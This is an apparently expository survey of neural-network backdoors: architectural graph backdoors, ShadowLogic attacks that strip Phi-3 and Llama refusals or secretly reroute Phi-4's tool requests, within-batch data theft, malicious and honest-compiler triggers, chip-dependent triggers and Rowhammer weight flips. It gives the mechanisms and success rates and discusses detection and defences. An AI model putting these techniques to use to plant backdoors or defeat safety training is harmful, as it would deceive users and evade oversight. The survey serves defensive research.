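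The added connection carries the input image straight to a late layer. Fixed operations along it compute two numbers for each small region, one that is large if the region contains white pixels and one that is large if it contains black pixels, and multiply them. The product is large only where both colours occur close together, as in a checkerboard, and it overwhelms the network's internal signals. An earlier version looked for a white block and could fire on any white patch. This is a problem for the attacker because the network can learn to cancel accidental firing during training.

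On CIFAR-10, the checkerboard cut the backdoored network's accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is chance. An untampered network scored 81.4% and lost only a few points when the checkerboard was present. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then retrained backdoored networks from scratch to recognise the faces of twelve celebrities. As expected, this removed backdoors stored in the weights, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance. In the published examples, the network labelled every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith. The attacker could not choose that label, because the design only disrupts the network and the weights the victim trained determine the resulting error.

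Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed both restrictions, so that the attacker can choose the trigger and the result. They built logic gates from operations that have no learned numbers. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1:

NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

Here sign gives 0 for zero and 1 for any positive number. If a and b are both 1, the sum is 0, so the output is 0. Otherwise the sum is 1 or 2 and the output is 1, which makes this a NAND gate. Combining NAND gates can produce any logical rule, including one that fires on one exact pattern.

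Their argument that such a backdoor survives training is short. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let d(x) be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The backdoored network computes:

f(x) × (1 − d(x))

With the trigger present, the result is zero whatever the weights are, so training can't correct it, even on images that contain the trigger and have correct labels. Without the trigger, the network trains as if the extra operations were absent. Langford and colleagues confirmed that the trained weights were identical to the last bit.

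One taxonomy divides the possible backdoor designs into twelve types, according to whether the detector uses stored constants, how its signal travels through the network, and whether the attacker wants a particular answer or just a wrong one. All twelve succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 with no loss of clean accuracy. Eleven slowed the network by 3.5% to 8%, while the twelfth made it more than a hundred times slower.

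The same edits work on a trained model. When Langford and colleagues loaded trained weights into backdoored versions of a ResNet18, accuracy stayed at about 93%, except in one version with a deliberately imprecise detector, where it fell by 2.2 points. An attacker can therefore plant the backdoor before training or long afterwards, when converting the file.

The guarantee covers only changes to the weights. A user who loads the published weights into a clean copy of the network avoids the backdoor. Langford and colleagues also placed small trainable layers before and after backdoored networks. These distorted the trigger before it reached the detector, which disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

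### Whether people notice

Langford and colleagues showed network code to 11 people from one university's computer science department, including five undergraduates and five doctoral students. Participants first chose between pairs of networks without being warned about backdoors. When one network had a backdoor, they preferred it a third of the time, mostly for reasons such as coding style and familiarity.

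Reviewers then had two minutes to search each network, knowing that it might contain a backdoor. They found the backdoor in about 37% of the reviews of tampered networks, and wrongly suspected something in 40% of the reviews of clean ones. They most often suspected a standard piece of code that downloads trained weights. One real backdoor used letters from other alphabets that look like an ordinary "x", so two different variables appeared identical.

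Langford and colleagues call these results anecdotal, and the sample is too small to estimate how often professionals would miss a backdoor. Two minutes is also far less time than a serious security review would take. In January 2024, the researchers gave the same six backdoored networks to two chatbots. Google's Bard found many of the backdoors but also raised false alarms, and GPT-3.5 found none. Current models are much better at reading code, so this comparison is out of date.

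### ShadowLogic

In October 2024, the security company HiddenLayer announced its own version of the technique, called ShadowLogic, in *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024). HiddenLayer edited stored graphs directly, mainly in the ONNX format, and demonstrated the backdoors on three kinds of model. An image classifier labelled each of the eleven example pictures containing a red square as a tench, a type of fish. A video object detector stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view. Microsoft's Phi-3 language model replied to a secret phrase with a fixed sentence.

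Another version of the classifier changed every answer of "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian". The trigger was the model's own answer, so nobody had to alter the picture.

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, used the technique to bypass a language model's safety training. Earlier research found that refusal corresponds roughly to one direction in a model's internal signals. When the prompt contains the secret phrase, the edited graph shifts the signals away from that direction. The share of harmful test requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% in Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights. Responses took about 1.2% longer. The paper describes ordinary answers as visually indistinguishable from the original model's but gives no benchmark scores.

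Someone who can edit a model's file could run an uncensored copy instead, so this backdoor is most useful when somebody else hosts the model. A backdoor that acts against the user is useful in more settings. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) altered the graph of Phi-4 so that web requests made through its tools passed through the researcher's server, while the model's reply still named the address the user had asked for. The attack needed no secret phrase because the added operations detected the model's own tool calls. Divyanshu does not report a success rate over repeated trials.

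### How well the persistence claim holds up

HiddenLayer said in its 2024 announcement that these backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but its technical account included no test of this. The company published one ten months later in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025). The test used a small image classifier that decides whether a person is in view. A red square was the trigger for "no person". Ring and Divyanshu compared a graph backdoor with one learned from doctored images, then fine-tuned both models on clean images.

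| Model | Clean accuracy | Marked images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Learned backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Learned backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning reduced the learned backdoor's effect to the level seen in a model with no backdoor and did not affect the graph backdoor. The graph backdoor still worked after conversion from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast processing. The test covered only one small network and one short round of training, but the result agrees with stronger evidence from Langford and colleagues, whose argument applies to any amount of training as long as the added operations stay in place.

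Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that persistence through fine-tuning is untested for language models, but call it plausible. It probably depends on what the added operations do. Fine-tuning should not affect a backdoor that replaces the model's output with a fixed sentence, because that sentence does not depend on the weights. The attack on refusals adds a direction calculated from one model's internal signals, and fine-tuning could change those signals enough to weaken the attack, even if the detector still recognised the phrase.

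HiddenLayer sells a tool that scans models for such backdoors, and both *Persistent Backdoors* and *Agentic ShadowLogic* end by recommending it. The company therefore has an interest in making the threat look serious, which is a reason to separate its test results from its predictions. The evidence for the basic mechanism doesn't depend on HiddenLayer, because university researchers had demonstrated it independently two years before the ShadowLogic announcement.

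### Leaking one user's data to another

Servers often process requests from several users together as a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. The graph should keep each request's data separate. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, designed graph backdoors that break this separation. The attacker, an ordinary user of the service, sends a request containing a trigger, and operations added to the graph then copy data between that request and others in the batch.

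One version sends the attacker a copy of another user's answer, and another sends the victim an answer the attacker chose. Küchler and colleagues did not run separate experiments on these two versions, but both should work every time the trigger fires because they only copy numbers. The copying starts too late to capture the victim's question, so the attacker applies a stored change to one or two of the model's layers to steer it into repeating the question in its answer.

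Steering is less reliable than copying. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates, in percent, across seven choices of layer, with the unedited model's rate in brackets. For repeated questions, the range also covers two wordings of the answer.

| What the model should do | Gemma, 2 billion weights | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | Apertus, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's question | 7–93 (8) | 83–100 (6) | 63–99 (5) |
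| Refuse the request | 9–100 (0) | 40–100 (29) | 25–100 (11) |
| Threaten to report the user | 3–99 (2) | 85–100 (0) | 34–100 (0) |

The attack barely worked with some choices of layer, but an attacker can try them all in private and use the best. The attacker can't choose who shares the batch, which is a harder problem. Küchler and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to target a particular person and indiscriminate eavesdropping more realistic.

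They also wrote a program that can prove a graph keeps users' data separate. It numbers the users in the batch and follows each user's data through every operation. For each value in the graph, it stores only the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced it. A value that depends only on user 2 has the pair (2, 2). If an operation combines it with data from user 5, the result has the pair (2, 5), and the unequal numbers show that the two users' data mixed. Model weights don't come from any user, so they don't affect the pair.

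Küchler and colleagues ran the program on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found that 269 let one user's data influence another's. It reached neither verdict on the other 1,050. The program can't handle graphs in which the size of the data depends on its content, and it has no rules for some operations.

All 269 leaks appear to be accidental. They come from a standard operation that quantizes signals while the model runs and sets the scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. One user's unusually large signal therefore makes the rounding coarser for everyone in the batch. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit.

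Each proof covers a single set of input sizes. A backdoor could be built to act at a different size, so an operator has to check every version in use. The program also tests only for mixing between users, so it would not detect the stop-sign backdoor above, which affects only the person who submits the photograph.

### Reading the graph

In principle, anyone can inspect a stored graph. Netron, a free program, draws it as a diagram, and in a small classifier an extra branch from input to output is easy to see. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting every design that has such a branch. Some later backdoors don't need one. One in Langford and colleagues' user study reads only the network's output scores, as does the edit that relabeled German shepherds as Pomeranians.

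Harmless networks can also look suspicious. Many use connections that skip layers, and Langford and colleagues found that part of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, looks much like a backdoor. Torchviz, a tool for viewing networks, shows only components with learned weights, so most architectural backdoors don't appear in its diagrams.

Blocking particular combinations of operations wouldn't help much, because an attacker could use others. In a search limited to four operations, Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a NAND gate and another 7,709 that were nearly exact. They suggest banning long chains of operations without learned weights, but some legitimate functions use such chains and would need exemptions.

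An attacker can also avoid an obvious "if". In the stop-sign example, multiplying by g and 1 − g has the same effect and uses the most common kind of arithmetic in the file. Schulz and colleagues say they disguised their condition in a similar way. They did not test whether the disguise fools a scanner. They also acknowledge that anyone with a trusted copy of the graph can see their additions by comparing the two. Even careful inspection of the file can't reveal logic that a malicious compiler adds later.

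Commercial scanners look for suspicious structures automatically. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes rule PAIT-ONNX-200, which flags architectural backdoors in ONNX files. It says such a backdoor is typically a parallel path from input to output and advises users to inspect the graph in Netron. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* describes a similar rule covering hidden layers, bypasses and conditional paths. Neither gives an error rate or the exact test. JFrog, which competes in this market, says existing model scanners in general have a "staggering rate of false positives".

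### Whether anyone has found one in the wild

Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, contradict themselves on whether such backdoors have been confirmed in the wild. In one passage, they call the models flagged on Hugging Face suspicious and note that no public analysis has shown that the flagged branches can be triggered. In another, they write that scanner findings provide the "first confirmed examples" in the wild, with hidden branches that lay dormant until specific inputs arrived.

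Protect AI's own publications support only the cautious version. *4M Models Scanned* (2025), which the survey cites, reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These figures cover every type of problem the scanner looks for, including files that can run malicious code when loaded, and do not count graph backdoors separately. A line about identifying "additional architectural backdoors" refers to extending the detection rules from ONNX to other formats such as TensorFlow. Protect AI also says it is still working to reduce false alarms and missed cases. The description of PAIT-ONNX-200 names no affected model, trigger or incident.

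Individual scan results add little evidence. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* rate two small game-playing models "Suspicious", but neither identifies a trigger or the part of the graph that caused the alert. The survey's own example, SoccerTwos, is also a game-playing model, and all three games come from the same set of practice environments, so the rule may be flagging the way one export tool lays out its graphs. In July 2026, the scanner gave the same verdict to a model published by NVIDIA, according to *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*. A false alarm seems much more likely than an attack by NVIDIA on its own users.

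The survey is unreliable on related points too. It says ShadowLogic persisted after full retraining on ImageNet, but HiddenLayer's 2024 account describes no retraining. It also calls the participants in Langford and colleagues' study professional reviewers, although they were mostly students.

Hugging Face hosts at least one file presented as a graph backdoor, *Insecure-Model-Examples / backdoor.onnx*, uploaded by the user zm1990s. The repository's name shows that the file is a demonstration, not an attack. No one has publicly confirmed a case of a graph backdoor being used against real users. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because confirming one would require finding the trigger, and the published scan results give only a label.

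## Backdoors that appear when a model is compiled or moved to another chip

Comparing a model file with a trusted copy reveals edits to its graph, but the model is compiled after that check, and the compiled code doesn't look much like the file. A malicious compiler can add a backdoor during compilation. Compiling the model with a legitimate compiler or moving it to another chip can also activate a backdoor that an attacker prepared in the model.

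### Thompson's compiler

The worry about malicious compilers is much older than deep learning. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described how to hide a backdoor in a compiler so that nobody could find it by reading source code. He first changed the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew.

Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this rule, so he added a second. Programmers write the C compiler in C and use each version to compile the next. The second rule recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both rules into the new version. After compiling the altered source once, the attacker can delete both rules from it. The source code is then clean, but the working compiler passes the rules on to every version compiled with it.

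Thompson concluded that inspecting source code cannot protect people who rely on an untrusted compiler. He added that tampering would be even harder to find at lower levels, such as in a processor's microcode.

### ImpNet: a malicious compiler for neural networks

Clifford and colleagues applied part of this idea to neural networks. Their attack, ImpNet, alters TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, but omits the step that hides the change from people who read the compiler's source.

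TVM starts with a model's graph of operations, turns it into a more detailed form that spells out loops, memory and parallel work, and then produces code for a particular kind of processor. ImpNet changes one function so that the compiler adds operations to the graph just before the more detailed stage. These operations look for a trigger and return the attacker's answer if it is present and the model's real answer if it is not. Other attacks write similar operations into the model file, but ImpNet's never appear there, so inspecting the published weights and the code that defines the network does not reveal them.

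The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between uses of the word "and". One example uses seven gaps of up to nine tokens each, which allows about 4.8 million patterns, and Clifford and colleagues found no match for their pattern in Wikipedia. A classifier flagged a threat to blow up buses and trains as harmful, but it let a similar text through when the "and"s had the right spacing. The trigger detector compares tokens with each other instead of looking for a particular word, so the same pattern works with blank Braille characters. These look like spaces in many typefaces, and the attacker can insert them into any existing text.

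For images, the attacker chooses a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in an area with little contrast. Each of the three colour values in each pixel either equals the patch's average or differs from it by one step, which is too little for a person to see. These 300 two-way choices allow 2^300 possible patterns, far too many for a defender to search.

Like graph backdoors that follow an exact rule, the attack succeeded every time and did not change accuracy on ordinary inputs.

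Clifford and colleagues also looked for ImpNet in a compiled BERT model using Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from machine code. The program's overall structure was unchanged, but one function had grown by about 600 lines, from roughly 12,000, and called three extra functions whose names hinted at their purpose. An attacker who distributes the compiled file could remove those names, and 114 other functions already lacked meaningful names. Someone who knew exactly what to look for might find the backdoor, but a general search would be very hard.

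They assessed most other defences by argument, without running them. Defences that repair weights or filter training data can't help, because the backdoor is in neither. Tests that compare a model before and after compilation find no difference on ordinary inputs. Auditing the compiler's source could expose an attacker who contributed code to an honest project, but someone would have to read it line by line, because the code contains no programming error for an automatic tool to catch.

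Adding noise to the input is a more promising defense. JPEG compression or small random changes would disturb the image trigger described here. An operator could also run every input twice, once with noise, and treat completely different answers as a warning. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger with enough redundancy to survive the noise. Compiling each layer separately would prevent the compiler from connecting the model's input directly to its output. But a malicious compiler could still carry the trigger to the last layer by making each layer copy it into an unimportant part of its output.

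Clifford and colleagues planned a second version that would be harder to spot in the code. Two parallel processes, one computing the normal output and the other the malicious output, would write to the same place in memory. The malicious process would finish last, and so overwrite the normal output, only when the trigger was present. This didn't work because TVM turned the parallel processes into sequential ones.

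### Why an honest compiler changes the numbers

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so −100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to −100,000,000. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

Neural networks add up long lists of products, and compilers and chips split these sums in whatever way is fastest. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added up the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, on two NVIDIA processors. The exact answer is 1. An A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905, because they grouped the additions differently.

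Such a difference usually has no visible effect. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, it matters when a language model rates two possible next words almost equally. A tiny change can then reverse their ranking, and all the text that follows may differ.

Changing the software that runs a model often changes the wording of its long answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B on 256 school mathematics problems, using two interchangeable software libraries for one part of the computation. The model always chose the most probable word, so there was no deliberate randomness. The two libraries led to different text on 55.1% of the problems, while repeated runs with the same library differed on only 0.86%. Accuracy was similar, at 90.2% and 92.6%. Different wording after a change of software is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

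### Preparing a classifier for compilation

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen and colleagues used these differences to build a backdoor called DcL-BD, whose trigger has no effect until an unmodified compiler processes the model. Compilation barely changes the outputs, so DcL-BD exploits the small change with an activation function, the simple non-linear step between layers. A common activation function turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the original model's signal is just below zero and the compiled model's is just above, the original passes on zero and the compiled model passes on a small positive number, which later layers can enlarge.

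Suppose a marked image produces a signal of 2.000000 in the original model and 2.000001 in the compiled one. The attacker sets the layer's bias to subtract 2.0000005.

| | Ordinary image, either model | Marked image, original model | Marked image, compiled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | About 1.2 | 2.000000 | 2.000001 |
| After subtraction | About −0.8 | −0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
| After activation | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
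| After multiplying by 10,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A signal of 5 can easily change the label. A single weight of 10,000,000 would look suspicious, but an attacker can spread the amplification over many units and layers.

The attacker builds the model in three steps, after splitting it at its first activation function:

- **Trigger.** The attacker adjusts a small patch until marked images produce larger signals in the first part of the model than any ordinary image does.
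- **Threshold.** The attacker runs ordinary and marked images through both the original and the compiled first part. For each channel, a program searches for a threshold that most marked images exceed in the compiled version and that the other three combinations mostly stay below. The attacker subtracts this threshold by changing the bias.
- **Training.** The attacker trains the second part to give the chosen label when the signal passes the threshold and the correct label otherwise.

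Compiled code usually doesn't provide the gradients that training needs, so the attacker uses the compiled first part of the model only to produce signals and trains the ordinary version of the second part on them. This works because the compiled and ordinary versions of the second part behave almost identically given the same signal.

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics card. The table shows the range of attack success rates, in percent, across these six combinations of compiler and hardware.

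| Images | Classifier | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 10.4–10.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 9.7–10.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 1.3–1.5 | 99.99–100 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 1.0–1.1 | 99.9–100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet34 | 0.6–1.9 | 99.9–100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNeXt29 | 0.6–1.1 | 96.6–100 |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of 100%, which is slightly too high. Before compilation, the success rates were close to what a clean classifier would produce by chance. On ordinary images, the original and compiled models gave the same label at least 99.9% of the time. Accuracy was up to three percentage points lower than a clean model's, but a user would not notice the loss without a clean model for comparison. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models.

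The attack also reached 100% with two other compilers, TensorRT and MLIR, and about 99% with the language models BERT and RoBERTa, where the trigger was an innocuous sentence, such as a disclaimer at the start of a review. The attack needs both the threshold and the optimized trigger. Without either one, the CIFAR-10 ConvNet gave the attacker's label to about 66% of marked images both before and after compilation, so it had an ordinary, visible backdoor.

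### What the 31 natural triggers mean

Chen and colleagues also looked for such effects in models that nobody had tampered with. They used PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card to compile 100 of the most-downloaded image models on Hugging Face. For each model, they adjusted ordinary photographs until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed the label. If it did, they kept replacing the least important pixels with random values as long as the label still changed at least 80% of the time. They counted the remaining pixels as a "natural trigger" and found such triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

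No one planted the patterns found for these 31 popular models, and there is no evidence that anyone has used them, so the result does not show that the models contain backdoors. The patterns are also much less useful to an attacker than the trigger in a deliberate attack. Each pattern comes from an image tuned to sit between two labels, and compilation switches the model's output from one to the other, so an attacker can't freely choose the label. The patterns are also large. In one example, the search removed 25,373 pixels, so about half of the image had to stay fixed if it was the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

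The finding shows that checking a sample of ordinary images can't prove that a compiled model always agrees with the original. Practically any classifier has near-ties, so a single disagreement would be unremarkable. This disagreement is more surprising because it survives random changes to thousands of pixels, which would normally move the scores much further than compilation does. The paper does not explain why the near-tie lasts. A different search might have found patterns in the other 69 models too.

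### Language models that need a word and a compiler

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) next aimed to make the effect work across many prompts in modern language models. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, they prepared seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each meant to give a wrong answer only when the prompt contains a trigger word and the operator has switched on a faster way of running the model.

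They ran marked prompts in both ordinary and fast runs and measured how the internal signals differed at a layer near the end of the network. They then replaced 200 rows of that layer's weights with a vector in the direction that best separated the two kinds of run. This is meant to make the signal negative in an ordinary run, so that the activation function suppresses it, and positive in a fast one. Finally, they trained the later layers on all four combinations of marked or unmarked prompts and ordinary or fast runs, much as in DcL-BD.

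The tests used decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a review is positive or whether a treatment is safe. The table gives the average percentage of marked prompts that got the attacker's answer, calculated from the paper's results.

| Faster method | Ordinary run | Fast run |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's compiler | 11 | 85 |
| CUDA Graphs | 41 | About 60 |
| 8-bit quantization | 4 | 95 |

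Quantization changes the numbers far more than compilation does, and it gave the attacker the clearest signal. CUDA Graphs mainly replays a recorded series of operations with less delay, so it leaves little numerical difference to exploit. Wang and colleagues present all three as working attacks, but a model that gives the attacker's answer 41% of the time in an ordinary test is poorly hidden, and 60% is not far from the 50% expected by chance.

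Even the compiler results come from only 80 test prompts per task and a single training run. The researchers compared the scores of the two possible answers instead of letting the models write freely. In their one example of a free-form reply to a hacking request, the ordinary run begins with an apology but then gives the same "strategy" as the compiled run, so this example is weak evidence that compilation alone can remove a model's safeguards.

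### Backdoors that depend on the chip

A company might test a model on a cheap graphics card and run it on a more powerful one. Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows both devices can prepare a model that labels a chosen image correctly on one and wrongly on the other. The image contains no added pattern, and an investigator who checks the image on the test machine would see the correct label.

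The attack first moves the chosen image to the boundary between two labels by minimising this quantity on one device:

loss = α × D + β × E + γ × C

D is the gap between the two highest scores. E is a penalty that applies if the correct label no longer has the highest score. C is the sum of the squared changes to the weights, which keeps the model's other answers much as they were. The coefficients α, β and γ set how much each term counts.

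At that point, the image is close to a tie but will usually still get the same label on both devices. The attacker therefore makes 256 slightly different copies of the model and runs each on both devices until one copy gives two different labels. Half the copies have some of their weights reordered. This wouldn't change the output in exact arithmetic, but it changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. In each of the other copies, the attacker alters five bits of the weights before publishing the model. If no copy works, the attacker repeats both steps, up to six times in all.

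Möller and colleagues tested three image classifiers on five NVIDIA set-ups: an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000 and an A100 divided into virtual sections. They used 100 randomly chosen images for each pair. At 32 bits, average success for each device was between 94% and 100%, apart from one pairing. ResNet-18 produced exactly the same numbers on the ordinary and the divided A100, so the attack had no difference to exploit and always failed. In the two 16-bit formats, success was above 99% for all the other pairings. Half of the altered models kept at least 99.8% of their original accuracy.

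For ViT, one of the three classifiers, moving the image to the boundary was enough in 56% of cases. Reordering weights raised this to 90%, altering bits instead raised it to 94%, and doing both raised it to 96%.

An attacker can also target one device while the other four still give the correct label. This succeeded at least 90% of the time with ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2, and between 64% and 93% of the time with ViT. Success stayed above 50% with up to four chosen images in the same model, but the attack became ineffective with more. DcL-BD needs a visible patch but works on any image that contains it, so it suits an attacker who can't predict the exact input.

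The attack doesn't need the differences to start in a particular layer. In ViT, most of them came from the first layer, while in the other two classifiers they built up gradually. Möller and colleagues restricted all changes to ViT's first layer, including on pairs of devices where that layer gives identical results. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time, because small differences in later layers were enough to change the prediction.

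### How large the differences must be, and how easily they disappear

The attacks on honest systems depend on far smaller differences than quantization attacks do. In the earlier 8-bit example, rounding changed a weight by up to 0.005. The A100 and H100 results for the sum above differed by less than 0.000001.

| Attack | Difference it needs | Inputs affected | Success after further training on clean data |
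|---|---|---|---|
| ImpNet | None | Any with the trigger | Unaffected |
| DcL-BD | A small shift in an early signal, in the same direction for most marked images | Any with the trigger | 5–24% |
| Wang and colleagues, with PyTorch's compiler | A small shift near the end of the network that follows a common pattern | Most with the trigger word | 0–2% |
| Möller and colleagues | Any shift that tips one near-tie | A few chosen images | 0–6% after one training step |

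It is unclear how small a shift DcL-BD can use. Chen and colleagues measured how compilation changes the final outputs of untampered models, not the signal to which the backdoor's threshold applies. They report differences from 10^-12 to 10^-6, but 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^-8 apart, so the smallest values are implausible for ordinary scores. Their table gives logarithms without stating the base. If these are natural logarithms, the differences range from about 0.00001 to 0.002, which would give the attacker considerably larger shifts to work with.

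Training on clean data works well because it shifts the weights by more than these attacks can tolerate. After a single step, at most 6% of the hardware backdoors still worked. DcL-BD was the most resistant. Its success rate fell from 100% to between 18% and 24% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, where chance is about 10%.

Changing the input or the number format is a less dependable defense. The hardware backdoors survived noise of up to about 1,000 times the smallest possible change in a 32-bit pixel value. For a value near 1, that noise is only about 0.0001, compared with about 0.004 for one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, so resizing or recompressing the picture would probably break the attack. Running a 32-bit model partly in 16-bit arithmetic left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working. Processing several images at once sometimes stopped the attack completely and sometimes had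 no effect.

In the language models, noise reduced the backdoor's average success rate with PyTorch's compiler from 85% to 47%. Higher precision reduced it only to 77%, but the models then kept the harmless answer on only 23% of prompts containing the trigger in ordinary runs, down from 89%. A tester who knew the trigger would therefore have found the backdoor much more easily.

None of these studies tested whether a backdoor survives an update to the compiler or graphics driver. Wang and colleagues say they did not cover different compiler versions, and Chen and colleagues used one version of each main compiler. An update could disable the backdoor, but only if it changes the order of additions in the operations the backdoor relies on.

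A backdoor prepared for one compiler may fail when the model runs on different software. When Wang and colleagues moved models prepared for PyTorch's compiler to vLLM, the average attack success rate fell from 85% to 55%, and some models lost the behaviour almost entirely. Changing only the compiler's optimization mode made little difference in the one model they tested this way. DcL-BD's transfer between compilers also varied widely. The backdoor in one VGG19 prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU worked in all six settings, while one in a ConvNet prepared for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU succeeded 99.8% of the time there but at chance level in the other five.

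ImpNet doesn't depend on rounding, so it would still work on a new chip or driver if the user recompiled the model with the malicious compiler. Installing a clean compiler protects models compiled from then on, but programs already compiled with the malicious one keep the backdoor until somebody recompiles them with the clean one.

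## How a bit flip in memory changes a weight

A compiled model's weights are in memory while it runs, and another user's program may be able to flip a few of their bits through Rowhammer without changing the model file, the graph or the compiled code. How much a flip changes a weight depends on the bit's position and the number format.

### One flip in an integer and in a floating-point number

A typical 8-bit quantized model stores each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, write the weight in terms of its eight bits, each of which is 0 or 1:

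weight = scale × (−128 × b₇ + 64 × b₆ + 32 × b₅ + … + 2 × b₁ + b₀)

The number 5 is 00000101 in binary. If the top bit flips, the number becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. With the scale of 0.01 from the earlier 8-bit example, a weight of 0.05 becomes −1.23. If the lowest bit flips instead, 5 becomes 4 and the weight becomes 0.04, a change of one rounding step.

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits:

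value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127)

E is the exponent bits read as a whole number. For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary.

| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

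In a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.5, flipping the top exponent bit raises the stored exponent from 126 to 254, which multiplies the weight by 2^128, while flipping the lowest exponent bit raises it to 127, which only doubles the weight. Exponent flips have the same effect in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, because it has the same sign and exponent bits and only shortens the fraction. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, and flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768.

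A bit flip can't make an 8-bit integer extremely large in this way. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) note in *TFL* that any flip leaves the integer between −128 and 127, so attacks on 8-bit models usually need more flips. The altered weight is at most about as large as the largest weight in its block.

### How Rowhammer causes a flip

Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory system refreshes each row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4 memory.

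To read a cell, the chip activates its whole row, which makes charge leak slightly faster from the neighbouring rows. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, some cells next to it lose enough charge to change value. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites tests in which the first flips appeared after about 139,000 activations in DDR3, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type used in phones. Newer chips are easier to disturb because their cells are smaller and closer together.

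Normal programs rarely activate one row this often, because the processor keeps recently used data in a cache. The attacker's program clears the data from the cache after each read. It also alternates between rows in the same bank, a section of the chip that can have only one row open at a time, so every read causes a new activation.

To change a chosen weight, the attacker's program first looks for weak memory cells. It fills its own memory with a known pattern, hammers one row after another and reads the pattern back. It records which bits changed, in which direction and how reliably.

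The attacker then has to get the victim's weights into those cells. A program can't choose where the operating system puts another program's data, but it can influence the choice. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) does this by exploiting how Linux reuses memory. Linux hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and tends to reuse the most recently freed page first. The attacker frees a page with a weak cell in the right position just before the system needs a page for the chosen part of the weights.

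Finally, the program hammers the rows on either side. It only reads its own memory, so the rules that stop it from writing to the victim's memory don't prevent the flips. The flips generally vanish when the machine restarts, and an investigator who then reloads the model from its file will find the original weights.

### What the attacker can't choose

Most memory cells never flip. Roy and colleagues cite 0.05% as the share that can. At that rate, a 4-kilobyte page would have about 16 vulnerable cells out of 32,768. Suppose the attacker needs one particular bit to change from 0 to 1, and half the vulnerable cells flip in that direction. About one page in 4,000 would be suitable, so the attacker could expect to find one in about 16 megabytes of memory. If the attack needs two particular bits in the same page, only about one page in 16 million would be suitable, which means searching about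 64 gigabytes. Real vulnerable cells are not spread so evenly, but the calculation shows why an attacker would rather change one bit in each of several pages than several bits in the same page.

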